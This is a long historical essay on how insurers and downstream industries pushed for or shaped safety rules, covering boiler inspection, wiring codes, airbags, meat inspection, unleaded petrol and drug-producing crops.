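British insurers campaigned for laws that would make owners liable for boiler accidents, and against government inspection. They told legislators about the injustices that injured workers suffered, and argued that owners had a duty to maintain their boilers. Fressoz points out their obvious interest in liability: an owner who might have to pay damages has a reason to buy insurance. They opposed government inspection because it threatened to replace their own inspection service, which brought in 17 of every 20 shillings they earned.

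The conflict became public in 1869, when three members of Parliament proposed a bill for the Board of Trade, a government department, to organise boiler inspections. Henry Hiller of the National Boiler Insurance Company objected in a letter to the department's president that official rules would hold back improvements. He suggested that the government instead recommend companies like his own and warn owners who ignored the advice that they would be liable for any injuries. Directors of another insurer travelled to London to lobby MPs. The sponsors withdrew the bill that August without a debate, and Bartrip thinks pressure from the private inspection bodies was probably the reason.

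In 1871 a parliamentary committee, whose chairman also sat on the committee of the Manchester association, rejected compulsory inspection. It recommended that the owner of an exploded boiler should have to prove that the accident was beyond his control. This would have suited the insurers well, but a bill to enact it failed for lack of parliamentary time. Parliament extended employers' liability in 1880, after long pressure from the trade unions. The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 required only that owners report explosions, and allowed the Board of Trade to investigate them. Later in the 1880s the unions backed bills for compulsory inspection, compulsory insurance or certificates for boiler attendants, but all of them failed, largely because the private bodies opposed them. Fressoz dates the first regulations for industrial boilers to 1902.

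The delay had other causes besides insurers. Bartrip stresses that no important group consistently wanted state inspection, and the unions took no interest until the mid-1870s. For part of the 1860s, the Home Office and the Board of Trade each tried to pass the problem to the other. Still, he concludes that private inspection almost certainly delayed government action, even though it reached fewer than one boiler in five in 1870. The boilers that most needed attention were covered by neither private nor public rules.

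The insurers might have supported a different kind of bill. In 1864 Fairbairn offered the government his association's inspectors in return for an annual grant and a fee for each visit, but the Home Office let the offer lapse. American states later adopted a similar arrangement.

Several states already had inspection laws. Maryland's act of 1872, recorded in the state's *Proceedings and Acts of the General Assembly, 1872*, fined owners who used an uninspected boiler. These early laws were often weak. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* reports that Hartford's inspectors found badly corroded boilers even where annual inspection was compulsory, because the law required only a pressure test with water.

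Stronger rules followed the Brockton explosion. According to J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015), the engineers' society helped to overcome manufacturers' complaints about "needless government interference", and Massachusetts passed a law in 1907. The society's national Boiler Code of 1914 grew out of that law. Insurers do not seem to have led either effort. During the Brockton investigation, a Hartford manager said that the defect had been "impossible to discover", which gave little support to the case for more inspection.

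Hartford influenced the content of the rules. According to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, Hartford issued its own boiler standards in 1888, and the manufacturers' association adopted them the following year. An insurance engineer sat on the eight-member committee that prepared the Boiler Code.

Insurers also gained a role in enforcement. The Maine Legislature's *Legislative Document No. 719* describes an arrangement in which insurers' own inspectors carried out the legally required inspections of the boilers their companies covered, at no cost to the state. Today, according to Cincinnati Insurance, insurers perform the inspections that almost every American jurisdiction requires, usually without charging the policyholder extra. Laws requiring these inspections send customers to insurers, whereas the British bill of 1869 would have taken customers away.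 Even so, Alabama's boiler law dates only from 2000, according to the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors' *NB-370, National Board Synopsis*.

### Steamboats and locomotives

Congress had regulated steamboat boilers long before Hartford opened. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes how public anger at disasters pushed Congress to act and how boat owners shaped some of the details. It describes no role for insurers.

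The law of 1838 passed after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151 people. It required inspections twice a year but did not say what inspectors should look for. The inspectors' only income was the $5 the boat's owner paid per inspection, so they had little reason to be strict. The law also made it easier to sue owners, but few people did, partly because many owners had too few assets to pay damages. Langlois and colleagues found no sign that this law reduced explosions.

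A second law, passed in 1852, moved the cost of inspection from the owners to the government. It required yearly boiler tests with water at one and a half times the working pressure, and it allowed inspectors to license engineers. Western boat owners supported several of these changes and persuaded Congress to drop a rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence.

Langlois and colleagues estimated the effect of the 1852 law using yearly figures for boats on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860. They modelled the logarithm of explosions per million person-miles, allowing for the trend over time, the age of the fleet and how crowded the boats were. The law's estimated effect was −1.049. Since *e*^−1.049 is about 0.35, this implies an explosion rate about 65 per cent lower than the model would otherwise predict.

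The law may not account for all of the improvement, because safety had been improving since the 1820s and a pump that kept boilers full while a boat was docked had come into wide use shortly before 1852. But when the researchers repeated the analysis as if the law had passed in 1848 or 1850, they found no significant effect. The law's estimated effect is similar in size to the gap between insured and other British boilers, and the law applied to careless owners as well as careful ones.

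Railway locomotives are a less certain example. Fitch reports that owners mostly left locomotive boilers uninsured and that explosions had caused heavy losses. A few years before he wrote, the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal regulator, began requiring companies to get its approval for how they designed, built and inspected these boilers. The number of explosions then seemed to fall, though he had only a year or two of figures.

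### How insurers' wiring rules became law

Fire insurers had less reason than boiler insurers to resist public inspection. A boiler insurer earned most of its income from inspecting, so a government inspector was a competitor. For a fire insurer, checking the wiring in every building was mainly an expense, and a city that did the checking would save the insurer money. This may help explain why fire insurers' private rules so readily became public regulations.

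The New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurers, started by issuing rules for electrical installation in 1881. These rules were of limited use if the switches and sockets were dangerous, and people could not always judge a product by looking at it. Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers supported from 1894, tested wires, switches, sockets and bulbs, and in 1898 it published a list of the devices it had approved. Professional organisations and other experts had agreed on a National Electrical Code in 1897.

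The insurers' premium discounts depended on both approved products and proper installation, so owners had a reason to ask for approved equipment and manufacturers had a reason to submit their products for testing. Cities and states later wrote the code into law, which made it binding even on owners whom the discount had not persuaded.

America would probably have had a wiring code without the insurers. Britain got one from its engineers in 1882, only a year after the New York insurers issued theirs. Even in America the insurers relied on the electrical industry for advice, and Thomas Edison's correspondence indicates that they asked his opinion of their standards. Their more distinctive contribution was a way to test products and a financial reward for using the safe ones. It is hard to say how many fires this prevented without comparing fires in buildings that followed the insurers' rules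 with fires in similar buildings that did not. The boiler figures allow a rough comparison of this kind.

The insurers' interest also had limits. A high-voltage wire in the street could kill a passer-by without costing a fire insurer anything. After a series of deaths alarmed the public, New York made electric companies bury their wires. The companies fought the city in court. The work briefly shut down most of the city's electrical system in 1889 and 1890, and New Yorkers celebrated the New Year by candlelight and gas.

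### Grading the enforcement of building codes

A city can adopt an excellent building code and then fail to enforce it. In 1992, Hurricane Andrew destroyed many Florida houses that did not meet the code already in force. American insurers responded with the community ratings that Ben-Shahar and Logue describe. Local officials can improve enforcement but do not pay the premiums, so the ratings influence them indirectly, through residents and builders who want cheaper insurance.

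There is reasonable evidence that building codes reduce losses. Florida houses built after the state strengthened its code have generally suffered less hurricane damage than older ones. Some of this difference is due to age, because old roofs fail more easily. The comparison also tests the codes rather than the insurers' ratings. A fairer test of the ratings would check whether towns that received a poor grade improved their enforcement faster than similar towns that insurers had not yet graded.

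## Did car insurers bring about the airbag mandate?

American car insurers campaigned for a federal rule requiring every new car to protect its occupants automatically in a crash, whereas British boiler insurers had used their influence to keep the state out of their business. The car industry, one of the most powerful in the country, opposed the rule. By 1998 the law required front airbags in all new cars and light trucks, so the insurers got what they wanted, though several other groups had wanted it too.

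An airbag is a fabric cushion that inflates almost instantly when a sensor detects a serious frontal crash. It appealed to regulators because most Americans didn't wear their seat belts. Nishida (1996), in *The U.S. Air Bag Regulations*, reports that only 11 per cent of drivers in a 1982 survey of 19 cities were wearing seat belts. The rules mostly called for *passive restraints*, which are devices that protect people without any action on their part. Carmakers could therefore comply with automatic belts, which wrap around the occupant when the door closes or the engine starts. Automatic belts added $40 to $150 to the price of a car, while regulators thought airbags would add $320.

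### Twenty-nine years from proposal to mandate

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1969 | The federal government proposes passive restraints for new cars |
| 1972 | Regulators set a deadline of August 1975 for front seats |
| 1974 | Congress bans the ignition interlock, a stopgap that kept a car from starting until people buckled up |
| 1976 | Transportation Secretary William Coleman suspends the requirement and proposes a trial of up to 500,000 cars |
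| 1977 | His successor, Brock Adams, drops the trial and orders passive restraints from the 1982 model year |
| 1981 | The Reagan administration delays the rule, then cancels it |
| 1983 | The Supreme Court finds the cancellation unlawful |
| 1984 | Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issues a new rule with an escape clause |
| 1991 | Congress passes a statute that requires airbags specifically |
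| 1998 | The last deadline in the statute, for light trucks, takes effect |

Between 1974 and 1976, General Motors offered airbags on large Buicks, Cadillacs and Oldsmobiles for $181 to $300. It had planned to sell 100,000 cars with airbags but sold about 10,000. According to Nishida, a consultant's report attributed the low sales to unenthusiastic dealers, buyers' doubts about whether the bags were safe, and the decision to offer them only on large cars. General Motors was still citing these sales in 1981 as evidence that the public would not accept passive restraints.

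By then carmakers planned to meet the 1977 rule with automatic belts in about 99 per cent of new cars, and owners could unhook most of these belts and leave them off. Raymond Peck, the new head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes car safety standards, concluded that the rule would cost about $1 billion a year and might achieve very little. He cancelled it in October 1981.

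### What the Supreme Court required

State Farm, a large car insurer, sued the following month. The fullest history of the dispute is *Safety Sells* (Albaum 2005). Albaum, who does not claim to be neutral, had been an executive at an insurer that supported airbags. He also sat for eighteen years on the board of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-backed research body that supported his study.

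By his account, insurers had divided up the political work, with Allstate leading on airbags and State Farm on bumpers. But Allstate's chairman did not want to lead an attack on the Reagan administration. State Farm appealed only because its general counsel persuaded the chief executive to do so, arguing that the rule would save lives and also save the company money. That appeal was the most important thing insurers did for airbags.

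In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an agency cancelling a rule must meet the same standard as an agency making one. It has to examine the relevant evidence and explain how the facts led to its choice. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had failed to do this for airbags. If owners were going to unhook their automatic belts, the obvious answer was to require airbags instead, but the agency's explanation did not discuss that option. Five justices also thought the agency had dismissed automatic belts too quickly, because an automatic belt keeps working until somebody unhooks it, while an occasional user of ordinary belts has to remember to buckle up on every trip.

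The Court sent the matter back to the agency without ordering it to require airbags, so the agency could in principle have cancelled the rule again with better reasons. In practice this would have been difficult. The Transportation Department's general counsel, James Burnley, told Albaum that the Court had set the hurdles too high for the department simply to rewrite its justification. The White House still disliked the rule, and Dole's officials began looking for a version it would accept.

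### The trapdoor

Dole's rule of July 1984 required passive restraints in 10 per cent of cars built after September 1986, rising to all cars built after September 1989. It gave extra credit for airbags. The rule would lapse if, by April 1989, states containing two-thirds of the population had passed laws that required people to wear seat belts and met federal criteria. Critics called this clause the trapdoor. Carmakers put $15 million into a campaign for state belt laws.

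Insurers wanted both belt laws and passive restraints, so they sued again. According to the Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*, they challenged only the trapdoor, while the state of New York also argued that the government should have chosen a stricter standard, such as compulsory airbags. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Elizabeth Dole* (1986), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected New York's argument and held that it was too early to decide the challenge to the trapdoor. Twenty states with 60 per cent of the population had passed belt laws, but apparently none of these laws met the criteria, so the rule would probably never lapse. The insurers complained that the trapdoor made it awkward for them to lobby for strong belt laws, but the court did not think this was a serious enough hardship. The Supreme Court declined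 to hear the case in 1987, according to a later Justice Department brief.

After losing the lawsuit, the insurers and their allies protected the rule by lobbying for state belt laws that would each fail at least one of the federal criteria. For example, the criteria called for fines of at least $25, but New Jersey set a maximum of $20. California's law contained a "poison pill", which would repeal the law if the federal government counted it towards the two-thirds. A lawyer at the firm that represented State Farm told Albaum that his firm had introduced the idea.

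This strategy weakened some belt laws. At the end of 1986, only 8 of the 25 states with belt laws allowed police to stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, and belt use was higher in those states. Albaum partly blames insurers and consumer groups for the weaker laws. The Transportation Department had estimated that belt laws in every state would save between 5,920 and 7,510 lives a year if 70 per cent of people complied. It estimated that airbags alone would save between 3,780 and 8,630, but only once every car on the road had them, which would take many years. The insurers were willing to weaken a cheap measure that could work immediately to protect an expensive one that would work later. The country eventually got both, and by 1994 about two-thirds of people were wearing belts.

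### Research, allies and discounts

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety gave the insurers their technical case. It observed drivers and found that they used easily detached automatic belts much less than other automatic belts. It also polled car buyers and challenged the government's lowest estimate of how many deaths airbags would prevent. Its president, William Haddon, had been the first head of the federal agency that became NHTSA, where he began the work on standards for protecting people in crashes. He later convinced State Farm's safety specialists that passive restraints were better, before the insurers put pressure on regulators over the issue.

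Insurers also paid the Yale economist William Nordhaus to weigh the costs and benefits. In 1981 he estimated that a passive restraint rule would bring net benefits of $2.5 billion. The only important difference between his analysis and NHTSA's was how many people would leave their automatic belts attached. An unsponsored study by Richard Arnould and Henry Grabowski supported the insurers less. They found large benefits from automatic belts but essentially none from airbags, because airbags cost so much.

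Public health groups and even the car workers' union supported State Farm in court, as the D.C. Circuit's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co* shows. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader also welcomed the insurers as allies. His *Insurance Companies Want Safer Autos* reported that many insurers wanted airbags in their company cars but could not find a carmaker that would sell them any. American airbag cars returned to production in small numbers for the 1985 model year because the federal government ordered 5,000 Ford Tempos.

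Premium discounts were the insurers' weakest tool. Nationwide offered them early, but State Farm refused to cut premiums until it had claims data to justify it. Federal officials asked why they should regulate on evidence that was too weak for State Farm to offer a discount. Other insurers offered discounts that did not favour airbags. In 1986, for example, GEICO took 30 per cent off some premiums for any kind of automatic protection, so a driver with an automatic belt that was easy to unhook saved as much as a driver with an airbag. State Farm began offering discounts in 1988, after carmakers had promised large numbers of airbags.

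Bigger discounts would probably not have been enough anyway. In 1983 the Transportation Department estimated that an airbag would save between $72 and $215 in insurance over a car's ten-year life, depending on how well it worked. Even if insurers had passed on the whole saving, it would not have covered the $320 the department expected an airbag to cost, let alone the carmakers' much higher figures. Most of the benefit of surviving a crash goes to the survivor and insurers cannot collect it, so they had reason to seek a law instead.

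### Why did insurers want airbags?

The simplest explanation is that fewer deaths and injuries would mean fewer payouts, and insurers would keep part of the saving until premiums fell to match. Kneuper and Yandle suggested a different motive in *Auto Insurers and the Air Bag* (1994), which Nishida summarises. They argued that airbags turn injury claims into repair claims. Repair claims are better business for insurers because they rarely end in an unpredictable jury award, as injury claims can.

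Suppose that airbags inflate in 1,000 crashes a year among one insurer's customers. Replacing them adds $800,000 to repair bills, at the government's estimate of $800 per airbag. Suppose the airbags also prevent four serious injury claims that would have averaged $200,000 each. The insurer's total costs do not change, so on the simplest explanation it gains nothing. On Kneuper and Yandle's account it does gain, because 1,000 bills that it can forecast closely have replaced four claims that could have led to jury awards of millions of dollars, and its premium income does not shrink.

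The simpler explanation fits the insurers' behaviour better. State Farm also led the campaign for stronger bumpers, which prevent the repair claims that insurers supposedly prefer. It told the appeals court that it expected the passive restraint rule to reduce its losses, although it could not say by how much. Both motives may have been at work, but the insurers' own records did not yet give much support to either. In 1988 an affiliate of the Insurance Institute reported that airbags had made no real difference to insurance injury costs, though few cars had them then.

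### Why airbag makers stayed quiet

The makers of airbags had the most obvious stake in a mandate. Nishida gives estimated net incomes for 1994 of $269 million for Morton International and $66 million for Breed Technologies, two companies that stayed in the business until the rule took effect. Yet airbag makers were much less prominent in the debate than insurers. They were small compared with the carmakers, who were their customers. At the 1981 hearings, three suppliers asked the government to encourage airbags but avoided supporting the standard itself. A joint association of suppliers, insurers and consumer groups did support it.

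Delay also removed some of the rule's natural supporters. Eaton, which had developed airbags with Ford, and Allied Chemical both gave up on airbags in 1978, when carmakers were turning to automatic belts. An insurer can survive a decade of postponements that might ruin a company selling only safety equipment, because people buy car insurance whether or not the rule passes.

### How much did the insurers change?

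Federal regulators, not insurers, put airbags on the agenda by proposing the rule in 1969. NHTSA's staff still supported the rule when Peck cancelled it, and Joan Claybrook, an associate of Nader, ran the agency under President Carter. Insurers supported passive restraints through most of the 1970s, while carmakers won repeated postponements.

Insurers' strongest claim to influence is their 1981 lawsuit against the cancellation of the passive restraint rule. Without a successful challenge, there would have been no rule for Dole to replace, and carmakers began dismantling their passive restraint programmes within hours of the cancellation. But Nader's group would probably have sued if insurers had not, since it had gone to court in 1978 to speed up the previous version of the rule. State Farm provided a leading law firm and an economic case, which may have improved the odds of winning.

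Insurers had a more distinctive influence in 1986, when their agreement with a carmaker carried weight because they had opposed the carmakers for so long. Ford told NHTSA that it could not solve the technical problems of passenger airbags before the 1990 model year. It warned that automatic belts would replace airbags unless cars with only a driver's airbag counted as complying for longer. NHTSA's administrator, Diane Steed, feared that agreeing would appear to undermine the rule, and suggested that Ford talk to the Insurance Institute. The Institute's board backed Ford but wanted the concession to end with the 1994 model year. Claybrook, by then at Nader's group Public Citizen, thought Ford was exaggerating the difficulties. NHTSA granted the extension in 1987, with the Institute's proposed time limit. Steed later said that the Institute's support had helped to confirm the safety benefit.

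Buyers then changed their minds. By February 1987, Ford had sold only 749 cars with its optional driver's airbag, which cost more than $800. In 1988 Chrysler announced that it would make airbags standard. News reports of drivers who had walked away from terrible crashes also did much to persuade buyers, and a Ford executive thought they mattered more than any company's marketing. In one of these crashes, in Virginia in 1990, two Chryslers with airbags collided head-on and both drivers survived. The Insurance Institute documented the crash and acquired the cars, and Chrysler used the crash in television advertisements. In the 1990 model year, 27 per cent of new cars had a driver's airbag. By 1995 almost all of them did.

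The 1991 statute did little for drivers of ordinary cars, because its first deadline was not until September 1996. It probably did more for passengers in light trucks, since only 18 per cent of new ones had a passenger airbag in 1995. Insurers and consumer groups backed the senators who pushed the statute through over a House committee's opposition.

Airbags also spread quickly in northern Europe in the 1990s without any mandate, which might suggest that Americans would have got them anyway. But Albaum thinks European demand grew out of good experience in the United States, and American carmakers had gained much of that experience because they had a deadline to meet. The insurers' campaign most likely made airbags common several years earlier than they would otherwise have been, though demand was the main reason they spread after 1988.

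### Children and aggressive drivers

Early airbags killed some of the people they were meant to protect. Lomasky (2010), in *Sudden Impact*, a critique of the mandate, points out that most of the victims were children in the front seat, either unbuckled or in child carriers that placed them close to the bag. In 1981 Ford had listed this danger among its reasons for dropping an airbag programme, and in 1984 the Transportation Department had acknowledged that it could not rule out deaths among small children, though it expected the benefits to be greater. Carmakers had used the danger, which proved to be real, to argue for delay.

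The rule may have made the problem worse by requiring American cars to protect an unbelted adult dummy in a crash at 30 miles an hour. In Europe, where most people already wore belts, airbags were often 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and reviews of small numbers of crashes found none of the serious problems seen in America. After the deaths, insurers and carmakers worked together to persuade parents to put children in the back seat and to develop standards for what Albaum describes as relatively harmless airbags.

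Another criticism is that people drive more dangerously when they feel protected. *Are Drivers of Air-Bag-Equipped Cars More Aggressive?* (Peterson, Hoffer and Millner, 1995) tested this idea with insurance data. According to Reason's *Nanny State* (1996), it found that among cars from the 1989 to 1993 model years, those with airbags had higher injury and collision claims. If airbags caused the increase, insurers had campaigned for a device that raised their own costs. But people who expected to crash may have been more likely to choose a car with an airbag, and replacing the bags makes repairs more expensive.

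Reason also cites an Insurance Institute study in which airbags reduced deaths in frontal collisions by 24 per cent compared with seat belts. Both findings could be true, because the Institute measured what happens after a crash occurs, while bolder driving would cause more crashes and could hurt pedestrians or people in other cars. NHTSA said in 1984 that it could find no convincing data that passive restraints encourage risky driving, and Nishida considered the wider question still open in 1996.

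## When do customers and downstream industries press for rules?

While American carmakers were fighting the airbag rule in the 1970s, the largest of them, General Motors (GM), wanted the government to regulate petrol companies. GM's new cars needed catalytic converters, devices that clean exhaust gases, to meet pollution limits, and the lead in ordinary petrol ruined the converters. GM could not sell these cars unless drivers could buy unleaded petrol. It was part of a *downstream industry*, meaning the firms that buy a hazardous technology, build on it or depend on it being safe.

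Unlike an insurer, a downstream firm can lose money before any harm occurs, because customers may stop buying as soon as they suspect a hazard.

### Why a buyer might want a law

A supplier's hazard can spoil a buyer's product, shut the buyer out of a market or damage its reputation. The buyer can usually deal with this itself. A bakery that distrusts a mill's flour can test each delivery, write a standard into the contract or use another mill. Such private regulation is quicker than getting a law passed, and the bakery keeps any advantage over less careful rivals.

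A bakery has more reason to press for government rules if it can't cheaply test its flour or switch mills, perhaps because there is no practical test or every mill has the same problem. It can also suffer when its competitors buy bad flour, if customers don't distinguish between bakeries.

Suppose 20 meatpackers export to a country that will ban them all if it finds one infected shipment (the figures are invented). Each packer has a 5 per cent chance of sending such a shipment in a given year, so the chance of a ban is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. A ban would cost each packer $10 million. If one packer pays for inspections that cut its own chance to 0.5 per cent, the chance of a ban falls only to about 62 per cent, which is worth about $170,000 to that packer. If all 20 do the same, the chance falls below 10 per cent, and each packer gains about $5.5 million. If inspections cost each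 packer $500,000 a year, none will pay for them alone, but all should welcome a law that requires everyone to inspect.

They would like the law even better if taxpayers paid for the inspectors. A packer that sold only at home would gain nothing from it.

### European bans and American meat

American packers had a problem like this in the 1880s. Pork can contain trichinae, tiny worms that sicken and sometimes kill people who eat the meat raw or undercooked. *Dangerous Meat* (Spiekermann, 2010) reports that Germany had recorded 8,500 cases and 513 deaths by 1880. Many Germans ate raw ham and sausage, so the country employed about 25,000 inspectors to look for the worms, mostly with microscopes. The inspectors found trichinae in about 4 per cent of American pork products.

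Italy, Austria and Hungary began banning American pork in 1879. Germany banned all American pork except ham and bacon in June 1880, and banned those too in 1883. Newman (2024) reports in *Playing the Defense* that American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882 and $59 million by 1889. Newman attributes the fall to the bans, but they were probably not the only cause. Spiekermann finds that German imports of American pork peaked in 1873 and 1874 and declined long before Germany restricted them.

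The large Chicago packers, such as Armour, Swift and Morris, were only partly third parties. They bought pigs from farmers and could not easily tell which ones were infected, but they also sold the meat. At first they hesitated to support federal inspection, because asking for it might suggest that their products were unsafe. In 1884 their lobbyist proposed voluntary inspection of exports at the packers' own expense, but by the end of the decade they wanted taxpayers to pay for inspection.

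They also fought over the details. According to Newman, a Senate bill of 1890 would have made inspectors examine meat at the port of export and required salted meat to be kept in salt for sixty days. Armour sent a former state senator to lobby Congress. Congress then allowed inspections in Chicago and required inspection of salted meat only for countries that insisted on it. The law passed on 30 August 1890, but Germany considered it inadequate. A second law, in March 1891, required inspectors to examine animals intended for export both before and after slaughter. It also offered voluntary inspection of meat sold across state lines, and the government paid for all the inspections.

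Germany lifted its ban later in 1891, but not only because inspection had improved. The United States was also threatening German sugar exports, which Spiekermann thinks helped. American Heritage notes that the 1890 law had allowed the president to exclude German imports if inspection did not satisfy Germany. Newman writes that Germany went on protecting its farmers after 1891. This is true in the sense that German officials inspected some American pork a second time, even though the ban had ended.

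Historians also disagree about whether the bans were really about health. Cafe Hayek's *If Only We Could Be Protected From the Disease of Rent-Seeking* (2016), a blog post by a critic of regulation, quotes the economic historian Gary Libecap, who believed that Germany was partly protecting its own pig farmers. Spiekermann considers the 1880 decree mainly a health measure, but describes how farming interests later used health fears to keep American meat out. Either way, the packers had the same incentive, because only an inspection system that Germany accepted could reopen the market.

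### Did the packers bring about the 1891 law?

*Our History*, by FSIS, the federal agency that now inspects meat, reports that both producers and packers urged the government to set up inspection so that they could compete abroad. Libecap (1991), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, gives more credit to other businesses. He links the 1891 meat inspection law to the Sherman Act of 1890, which restricted monopolies, and argues that both laws partly reflected a fear of the Chicago packers. The packers' cheap refrigerated beef was driving local slaughterhouses out of business, and farmers worried about having to sell their animals to a few powerful buyers.

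*Understanding the Rise of Regulation during the Progressive Era* (Law, 2024) explains that western cattle raisers and eastern slaughterhouses wanted inspection for nearly opposite reasons. The cattle raisers hoped it would prove that their animals were healthy, while the slaughterhouses hoped it would support their claim that Chicago beef was unwholesome.

Both explanations are probably partly true. The bans explain the compulsory inspection of exports well, while the coalition Libecap describes helps explain why the law also covered beef and trade within the United States. Without the bans, Congress would have had much less reason to start with salted pork for export in 1890. The packers' influence is clearest in the law's terms, such as where inspection took place.

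Because the system was designed for foreign customers, it protected Americans less. President Theodore Roosevelt told Congress in 1906 that the law stopped packers from exporting uninspected meat but let them sell it across state lines. Inspectors used microscopes to check exported pork for trichinae, but began phasing this out in 1902, as Germany was closing its market again, and had stopped by 1906. Spiekermann reports that nobody introduced these checks for the home market, though up to 100 million pounds of infected meat reached it each year. Americans usually cooked their pork, so they were at less risk than Germans, but some still fell ill.

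### Who paid for inspection in 1906?

The second major meat law began with public disgust. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, published as a book in February 1906, described filthy conditions in Chicago's packing houses, and meat sales fell. Roosevelt sent two investigators, who confirmed many of the complaints about dirt. Senator Albert Beveridge proposed compulsory inspection of meat sold across state lines, with the packers paying for it.

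Roosevelt supported funding inspection through a fee on each slaughtered animal, which he said would never exceed 8 cents. In a message to Congress on 4 June, reproduced in The American Presidency Project's *Special Message* (1906), he said he would have preferred the government to pay, but that Congress could then defeat the law by providing too little money, and would find this easy once the public lost interest.

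The packers' main spokesman, Thomas Wilson, told a House committee that the packers would accept as many inspectors as the government wanted, "provided we do not have to pay for them". He also wanted the law to cover smaller competitors, who avoided the cost of having inspectors condemn diseased animals. The packers' allies in the House rewrote the bill, and the Senate reluctantly accepted their version. The 1906 law set aside $3 million of public money a year, according to GovInfo's *Title 21*, an official edition of the statutes. An 8-cent fee on each of 37.5 million animals would have raised the same amount. The law made the funding permanent, which partly answered Roosevelt's concern, but Congress replaced it with annual funding in the 1930s.

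Some historians believe that large packers wanted the 1906 act all along, to burden small rivals with costs. Newman argues instead that the large packers were trying to turn a hostile bill to their advantage. By his figures, the number of interstate meatpackers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910, and he still regards the act as a favour to the largest firms at the public's expense. Law warns against this inference because a rule can help both big packers and consumers. He cites Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode, who found that the benefits of federal control of animal diseases far exceeded its costs.

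Public anger had already made the 1906 law likely, but the packers helped shape it and gained a subsidy. They had done more to bring about the 1891 law, when they needed a certificate that foreign governments would trust.

### How General Motors turned against lead

GM was more involved in leaded petrol than most buyers of the fuel were. Type Investigations (2000) reports that GM, Du Pont and Standard Oil of New Jersey put lead into petrol in the 1920s for profit. The additive, tetraethyl lead, stopped engines from "knocking", a problem caused by fuel burning unevenly that limited engine power. The Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which sold the additive, dates from August 1924, according to an EBSCO encyclopedia entry. GM and Standard Oil jointly owned Ethyl until selling it in 1962, so GM no longer shared in its profits when lead became a problem for GM's cars.

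Pollution rules created that problem. Ate Up With Motor's *Getting the Lead Out*, a history of one of GM's cars, explains that California limited car emissions from 1966 and the federal government from the 1968 model year. In January 1970, when tighter limits were clearly coming, GM's president, Edward Cole, called for unleaded petrol. Later that year, the Clean Air Act set a target of cutting emissions by 90 per cent by 1975. Without these limits, GM would not have needed converters and would have had little reason to care about the lead.

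GM did not welcome the limits themselves. Carmakers won a one-year delay in 1973, but temporary limits still applied to 1975 cars, and GM fitted converters to most of the cars it sold in America that year.

Carmakers could not use contracts to keep leaded petrol out of cars with catalytic converters, because drivers bought the petrol, and a few tanks of the leaded kind could ruin a converter. Unleaded petrol already existed, but before 1970 Amoco sold its lead-free premium only in the east and south, according to The Automobile and American Life (2016), a motoring history blog. Drivers would not want a car they could not refuel on a long journey, and oil companies had little reason to supply the whole country until many cars needed the fuel. A federal rule could make both industries change at the same time.

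### Two different rules about lead

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated lead for two reasons, under separate parts of the Clean Air Act. People often confuse the resulting rules.

| | To protect converters | To protect health |
|---|---|---|
| Date issued | January 1973 | December 1973 |
| What it required | Larger petrol stations had to sell an unleaded grade from July 1974 | Refiners had to reduce the average lead in their petrol in stages, from 1.7 grams a gallon in 1975 to 0.5 grams in 1979 |
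| Who challenged it | Amoco and other oil companies | Ethyl and other makers of lead additives |
| Result in the D.C. Circuit | The court upheld most of it in 1974 | A panel of three judges rejected it in 1975, but the full court upheld it in 1976 by five votes to four |

GM needed the first rule but had much less at stake in the second, the health rule, because lead from older cars without converters harmed the people who breathed it and cost GM almost nothing. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA to make it decide on the health rule. Ethyl argued that the agency had not proved that lead from petrol was harming anyone. The full court held that the agency could act on a significant risk of harm without proof that harm had already happened.

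The Cry Wolf Project's *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline* distinguishes the 1973 rule on unleaded petrol from the cuts in lead, which began in 1976, with further cuts in 1985 and 1986. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required all lead to be removed from petrol by 1996. Type Investigations omits much of this history when it dates the end of leaded petrol to 1986 and attributes it to the need to protect catalytic converters.

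The rule for converters made the health rule easier to meet. Refiners could at first average the lead across all their petrol, including unleaded. If half of a refiner's sales were unleaded, it could put a full gram in each gallon of leaded petrol and still meet a limit of 0.5 grams per gallon. As drivers replaced their old cars, the average would fall without any change to the leaded petrol.

GM's support mattered less than the emission limits, which explain both why GM changed its mind and why the EPA needed to act. Congress had given the EPA the power to regulate fuels that damaged emission controls, and the agency would probably have required unleaded petrol for any large carmaker that chose catalytic converters. GM's early announcement probably did make the change seem more practical, and oil companies could not count on the car industry to defend lead.

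### Food companies and crops that make drugs

In the early 2000s, biotechnology companies were growing crops genetically engineered to produce drugs or vaccines. They often used corn, which farmers already knew how to grow cheaply. Food companies worried that this corn would get into food, because corn pollen travels on the wind and grain from many farms is stored together. They had recently seen how expensive contamination could be. In September 2000, Kraft recalled taco shells containing StarLink, a type of corn that regulators had approved only for animals.

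The accident they feared nearly happened in 2002. ProdiGene, a Texas company, had grown corn in Nebraska the year before that contained a pig vaccine, and in 2002 some of it sprouted again among soybeans in the same field. About 500 bushels of the harvested soybeans went into a store holding 500,000 bushels. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) stopped the soybeans from leaving, but the whole store became unusable as food. In Iowa, the company had to destroy 155 acres of corn that might have picked up pollen from another of its trials. It paid a $250,000 fine and agreed to cover the clean-up, which cost about $3 million.

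None of the soybeans reached shoppers, but food companies could not be sure of catching the next mistake. Developers often kept the identity of their drug proteins secret, so the companies would not know what to test for. They also could not easily avoid suppliers who bought from shared grain stores. The Grocery Manufacturers of America, which represented the big food brands, pressed for stricter controls and urged developers to consider using plants that nobody eats.

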